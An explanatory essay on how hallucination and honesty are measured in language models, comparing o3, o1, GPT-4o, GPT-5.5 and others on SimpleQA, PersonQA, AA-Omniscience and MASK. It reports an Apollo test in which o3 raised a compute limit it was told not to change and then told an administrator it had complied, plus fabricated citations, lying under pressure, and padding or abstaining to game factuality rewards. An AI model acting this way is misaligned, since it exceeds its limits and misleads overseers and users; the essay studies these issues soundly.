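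In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward meant to teach this. An automatic checker counts the claims in an answer (T) and those that web searches support (F), and the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μH.

The first part rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. H is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and helpfulness count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

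The Meta researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most precise answers, then trained it with different versions of the reward. The results are averages over six sets of prompts. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | All claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.6 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
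| Precision | 40.1 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 48.8 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and helpfulness | 39.8 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The last two rows are the most direct test of the "more claims" explanation. With a small reward for detail, the model made the same number of claims as before, and 42 percent fewer of them were unsupported. With a larger reward, it made a third more claims and still had fewer unsupported ones. gpt-5-thinking also made nearly as many correct claims as o3, with far fewer false ones. The researchers' main model sets λ to zero and makes fewer claims than the original, although more of them are supported.

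#### Shorter answers and padding

Training the model to imitate precise answers raised precision by 11 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to write less. Rewarding detail encourages padding instead. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early version replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law, and the checker gave it full credit. This is why the version rewarded for both precision and detail had the highest precision, 74.5 percent, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest.

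*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a similar weakness in rewards based on a checklist, where an answer can cover every item and still be full of poor material. It proposes combining coverage with the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct.

#### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce any of them. Their rerun of Meta's method raised precision by only 1 point on biographies and 3 points on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. The rerun used a tenth of the original training steps and trained only a small add-on to the model, so it can't show that the full method fails. Still, nobody outside Meta has confirmed the large gains in the table.

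They also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36 percent of the rerun model's biographies. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Another of the five, KnowRL, gives the model a point for abstaining, and its released model declines to answer most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, but the score excludes questions the model declines, so declining was enough to raise it.

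Amatya and colleagues used each of the five methods to train the same starting model, then gave the resulting models the same tests. None did significantly better than the starting model, except in two results on long answers. The study did not include TruthRL, RLEC or the confidence reward, so it isn't direct evidence against them, but it is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

In *Only Say What You Know*, a reward based on the same kind of checker raised the F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 percent but left Qwen3-8B at about 65. The paper's own method, which teaches a model to label each step of its thinking as reliable or unreliable and then write its answer from the reliable steps, raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6 percent. Training the same model to decline whole questions instead lowered the score to 30.2 percent, because a declined answer contributes no supported claims.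 For long answers, leaving out individual claims evidently gives a much better score than declining to answer.

### What about o3's extra answers?

A model can therefore give more right answers without giving more wrong ones. When given documents, TruthRL's model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than before training, and Meta's model made more claims with fewer unsupported ones. But if a model starts answering questions it used to decline, and its knowledge and confidence haven't changed, it will get some of them wrong. Training helps by changing what the model knows or can use, or how well it chooses which answers to withhold.

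TruthRL's two-way reward, which rewards only right answers, produced much the same pattern as OpenAI reported for o3. After that training, Llama attempted 15 more questions per 100 when answering from memory, with a net gain of 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones. About 69 percent of the net addition was wrong for Llama and 61 percent for Qwen, compared with 59 percent for o3 on PersonQA. Llama and Qwen are small models and were tested on different questions, so the match may be partly luck. But their training before and after is known, and rewarding only right answers was enough to produce the pattern, so o3's extra errors need not have had another source.

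When the models had documents to consult, the same reward led Llama to give 14 more right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones, even though it almost entirely stopped declining to answer. Qwen gave 9 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so about 28 percent of its net added answers were wrong. Extra attempts added far fewer wrong answers when the models didn't have to rely on memory.

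## Does the choice of measure change which model looks more honest?

o3 got its reputation for hallucinating from a comparison with o1, which is also a reasoning model. GPT-4o is a more relevant baseline for the general question, because it is an ordinary chatbot tuned on human preferences. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that o3 got 54 percent of SimpleQA questions right and 46 percent wrong, while GPT-4o got 44 percent right and 52 percent wrong. On that test the reasoning model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

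OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card almost certainly lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini's PersonQA results under GPT-4o's name. The deep research card, published two days earlier, gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 0.50 and a hallucination rate of 0.30. By those figures, GPT-4o gave slightly fewer wrong answers than o3.

### o3 against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1

Each cell names the model that did better, followed by o3's figure and then the other model's. The SimpleQA results for o3 differ between the columns because OpenAI published them in different months.

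| | SimpleQA, GPT-4o | SimpleQA, o1 | PersonQA, GPT-4o | PersonQA, GPT-4.5 | PersonQA, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | o3 (54, 44) | o3 (49, 47) | o3 (59, 50) | GPT-4.5 (59, 78) | o3 (59, 47) |
| Wrong-answer rate (%) | o3 (46, 52) | o1 (51, 44) | GPT-4o (33, 30) | GPT-4.5 (33, 19) | o1 (33, 16) |
| Error per attempt (%) | o3 (46, 54) | o1 (51, 48) | o3 (36, 38) | GPT-4.5 (36, 20) | o1 (36, 25) |
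| Omniscience hallucination rate (%) | GPT-4o (100, 93) | o1 (100, 83) | GPT-4o (80, 60) | o3 (80, 86) | o1 (80, 30) |
| Net score | o3 (+8, −8) | o1 (−2, +3) | o3 (+26, +20) | GPT-4.5 (+26, +59) | o1 (+26, +31) |

o3 does better than o1 only on accuracy, but better than GPT-4o on most measures. The PersonQA differences between o3 and GPT-4o in wrong answers and error per attempt are small enough that they could be due to chance. In long answers, o3 and GPT-4o had about the same claim-level error rate with web browsing, but o3's was several times higher without it.

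o1 itself did better than GPT-4o on all five measures and both tests, going by the figures OpenAI published in December 2024. The first full-size reasoning model was therefore a clear improvement on the ordinary one, and o3 gave back part of that improvement. This is hard to square with a simple rule that reasoning training increases hallucination.

GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, beat o3 on every PersonQA measure except the Omniscience rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that it got 62.5 percent right and 37.1 percent wrong on SimpleQA, better than either of o3's published results. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time, and its greater knowledge is probably enough to explain these results.

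The exception arises because the Omniscience rate divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it didn't get right. GPT-4.5 got 78 of every 100 PersonQA questions right and 19 wrong, so its rate is 19 out of 22, or 86 percent. Deep research, which could search the web, got 86 right and 13 wrong. It gave fewer wrong answers than any model in the table, yet its Omniscience rate on PersonQA would be worse than any of theirs, at about 93 percent. The rate is useful for judging what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a false answer.

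#### The same model on different tests

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of measure. On PersonQA, o3-mini attempted only 37 questions in 100, which makes it look unusually cautious. On SimpleQA, it attempted about 95 in 100 and got 15 right and 80 wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini also declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because they could use their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. In the o1 card's figures, o1-preview declined about 14 percent of questions and GPT-4o about 1 percent.

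On BBQ, a test of social bias, the order was reversed. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". GPT-4o chose correctly on 97 percent of these and o1-preview on only 63 percent. o1 scored 96 percent, and o3 scored 94 percent according to OpenAI's o3 card. So o3 was nearly as good as o1 at choosing "unknown" when the question lacked the information, even though it declined far fewer PersonQA questions than o1 did.

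### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

Reasoning models released in 2026 also rank differently depending on the measure. In April, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57 percent. Its hallucination rate on the benchmark was 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also had the higher net score, 26 to GPT-5.5's 20.

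We can use these figures to work out how many questions each model attempted. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to get 43 fully right, and it gave wrong answers to 86 percent of those, or 37. If Opus 4.7 got c questions right, its net score was c − 0.36 × (100 − c) = 26, so c was about 46 and it gave about 20 wrong answers. The same calculation works for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had a hallucination rate of 50 percent and the highest net score, 33.

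| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 29% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding, and attempts here leave out partly right answers.)

GPT-5.5 attempted about 94 questions and Opus 4.7 about 65. GPT-5.5 gave 11 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, almost exactly the difference between o3 and o1 on PersonQA. The match is a coincidence, since the models and questions are different, but users face the same choice. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.66 of the credit for a right one.

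The hallucination rates, 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and 36 percent for Opus 4.7, exaggerate the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 gave fewer than twice as many false answers as Opus 4.7, and its error per attempt was only about a third higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.7 but a slightly lower error per attempt, and it got nearly as many questions right as GPT-5.5.

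GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, mostly through better recall, and its hallucination rate fell slightly. The Decoder's conclusion that GPT-5.5 "looks more like a step backward than a step forward" at declining questions it would get wrong is therefore too harsh, at least as a comparison with GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.5 did poorly on BullshitBench, another test covered in the same article, where giving more right answers can't compensate. The test consists of 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, on about 35 percent. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who reported the results, took this as a sign that reasoning models use extra thinking to rationalise nonsense.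 But with only 100 questions, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. Anthropic's models did best, which is consistent with Opus 4.7's lower Omniscience rate.

### How a model can lead without a low hallucination rate

By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on both accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67) on version 1.1 of the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4 percent. (The questions have changed since April, so these scores can't be set beside GPT-5.5's.)

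The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its Omniscience hallucination rate is therefore about 57 percent (12 of the 21 questions it didn't get fully right), roughly 14 times Gemini 4 Carbon's. Because the published figures are rounded, Claude's rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

A rate that high does little damage to the net score because it applies to so few questions. With accuracy c and hallucination rate h, the net score is

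c − h × (100 − c).

Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, after losing about 12 points for wrong answers to 57 percent of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly. If it had answered all 21 wrongly, its net score would still have been 58. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 percent would need an accuracy of about 68 percent to match Claude Fable 5.2's score.

Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places at different effort settings, and the lowest of those scores is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64 and its accuracy at most about 66 percent. Carbon also gave at most 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, however low its accuracy. If it got 60 right, it gave fewer than 2 wrong answers. It would then score higher than Claude Fable 5.2 whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one, so a lawyer checking case names might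 well prefer it.

LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent. Its name suggests it is a tiny model, with 1.7 billion parameters. It presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines most of them. A cautious model can therefore have a low rate however many answers it could get right.

Claude Fable 5.2 didn't guess more at maximum effort than at high effort. Its accuracy rose from 77 to 79 percent, and its wrong answers went from about 13 to 12 percent, a change smaller than the rounding error.

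### Errors, guesses and lies

None of these measures directly tests honesty. A model may give a wrong answer because it learned something false, guessed without saying so, or asserted something it had reason to think false. SimpleQA and PersonQA count all of these equally. They also count a lucky guess as correct, even if the model didn't say it was guessing.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, intending someone to accept it as true. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore inaccurate but honest.

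To apply this to a language model, they counted an answer as a belief if the model gave it consistently when it had no reason to lie. They first raised each fact in a human-written prompt designed to make lying useful. They then asked about it neutrally three times, and checked yes-or-no facts with two related questions. One fact was whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. If a model says yes when asked neutrally but denies it under pressure, the denial counts as a lie.

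The benchmark has 1,500 such cases. The table gives the share in which each model lied.

| | Lied under pressure |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 48.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

R1 lied less often than V3, although a smaller share of its claims in long answers were supported and it did worse on Li and Ng's tests. So R1 looks less reliable than V3 on facts but more honest under pressure. The difference between OpenAI's models is smaller and in the other direction, with o3-mini lying slightly more often than GPT-4o. Reasoning has no consistent effect in these comparisons.

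Across 27 models of different sizes, the more computation a developer had used for a model, the more accurate its beliefs tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.87), but the more often it tended to lie (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). The method may explain part of the increase in lying. A model with no consistent answer can't count as lying, and larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their responses could be counted as lies.

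MASK has the same weakness as several hallucination measures, because a model that evades every question gets a perfect honesty score. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers defended this, saying that such a model hasn't told an outright lie, but acknowledged in the same comment that lies of omission count as evasion even though they can mislead people.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and the automatic scoring agreed with them in 86.4 percent. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its statements had been true, and its replies matched their labels 83.6 percent of the time.

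MASK can't show whether o3's false answers on PersonQA are dishonest. Those questions don't pressure the model to lie, and many of the wrong answers are probably guesses. A guess that isn't marked as one fits neither of MASK's two categories. The chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, for example, had no consistent answer, so under MASK's definition it had no belief to contradict and wasn't lying.

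#### Signs of deliberate falsehood

Chains of thought provide some more direct evidence. For the o1 card, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 102,000 responses by o1-preview to artificial ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 43 responses, or 0.04 percent, as "intentional hallucinations", in which the model made something up and its chain of thought suggested it was aware of doing so. Most were responses to requests for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. In one case, the model listed several papers for a user discussing detectors, and OpenAI searched for the first, on X-ray optics, but couldn't find it.

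This rate is far below the 20 percent or so of PersonQA questions that o1 and o1-preview got wrong, but the two rates come from very different prompts. OpenAI didn't say what share of deceptive answers the monitor missed, and a model's chain of thought may not reveal everything that influences its answer. Still, the result suggests that plainly deliberate invention was rare in ordinary use compared with mistakes.

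Tests designed to provoke deception rank the models differently again. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gives models a goal, strongly encourages them to pursue it and creates situations in which deception would help. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 reports that the model scored lower than o1 and higher than GPT-4o on these tests, and its card for o3 reports that o3 also scored lower than o1. So o1 looks worse than o3 and GPT-4o on deliberate deception, although it gave far fewer wrong answers than either on PersonQA.

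o3 was not blameless. In one of Apollo's tests, a model had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. This is a clear case of asserting something the model had reason to think false, and it needed only one claim. After removing the images from a set of questions about them, OpenAI classified 87 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, which a count of claims does not explain.

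### Did o3 stop marking its guesses?

"More claims" could mean that o3 makes the same guesses as o1 but hedges them less. OpenAI has published no count of hedges for either model, so there is no direct test of this.

It could still explain much of the PersonQA gap if the grader, whose instructions are private, counts a hedged guess as declining to answer. A model could then go from 37 abstentions to 8, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, just by dropping its hedges. But a model that answered questions o1 flatly declined would show the same pattern.

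There is some evidence that training can remove signs of doubt. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning may teach models to be overconfident "even if their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty", because confident attempts that succeed earn a high reward. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers. But OpenAI was describing a general risk and didn't report how often o3 expressed a doubt in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer.

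A model's doubts can also disappear before it answers. For example, gpt-oss-20b ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong date for John Mylopoulos's fellowship. By then its answer matched its reasoning, so an honest report of its confidence would still have misled the user.

Hedges are useful only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, a small model rewarded only for correct answers stated confidences that identified its errors no better than chance. Making such a model add "I think" to its answers wouldn't help readers decide which to check.

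### Do more true claims excuse more false ones?

The argument for excusing the extra wrong answers is that the user also gets more right ones. o3 gave 12 more right PersonQA answers per 100 questions than o1. For someone who can check an answer quickly, even one with a 40 percent chance of being right may be a useful lead. A low wrong-answer rate is no achievement if a model gets it by withholding what it knows, and the rate doesn't count the useful answers users miss when a model abstains.

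The counterargument is that an honest speaker says when they are guessing. Suppose o3 had stated 63 answers plainly, with the same results as o1, and marked its other 29 as guesses.

| Per 100 PersonQA questions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 47 | 16 | 25% |
| Marked as guesses | 12 | 17 | 59% |
| All answers | 59 | 33 | 36% |

If the model marked its 29 extra guesses as uncertain, the user would get all 12 extra right answers and know which answers most needed checking. If it marked none of them, the user couldn't tell the guesses from the other answers and would have to treat every answer as 36 percent likely to be wrong, which would make the other answers less useful too. A grader that ignores hedges would give both versions the same score on every measure for short answers.

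This is the better argument, because marking guesses keeps the benefit that the defence relies on. But it also applies to ordinary models. GPT-4o answered 96% of SimpleQA questions and got more than half of those answers wrong, so replacing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not solve the problem.

How serious the fault is depends on what the user takes an answer to mean. In a quiz that gives nothing for "I don't know", everyone understands that contestants will guess, so a wrong guess isn't a deception. But someone who asks a chatbot when a person was born, and gets a date with no sign of doubt, will usually assume the chatbot has grounds for it, so a guess can mislead them.
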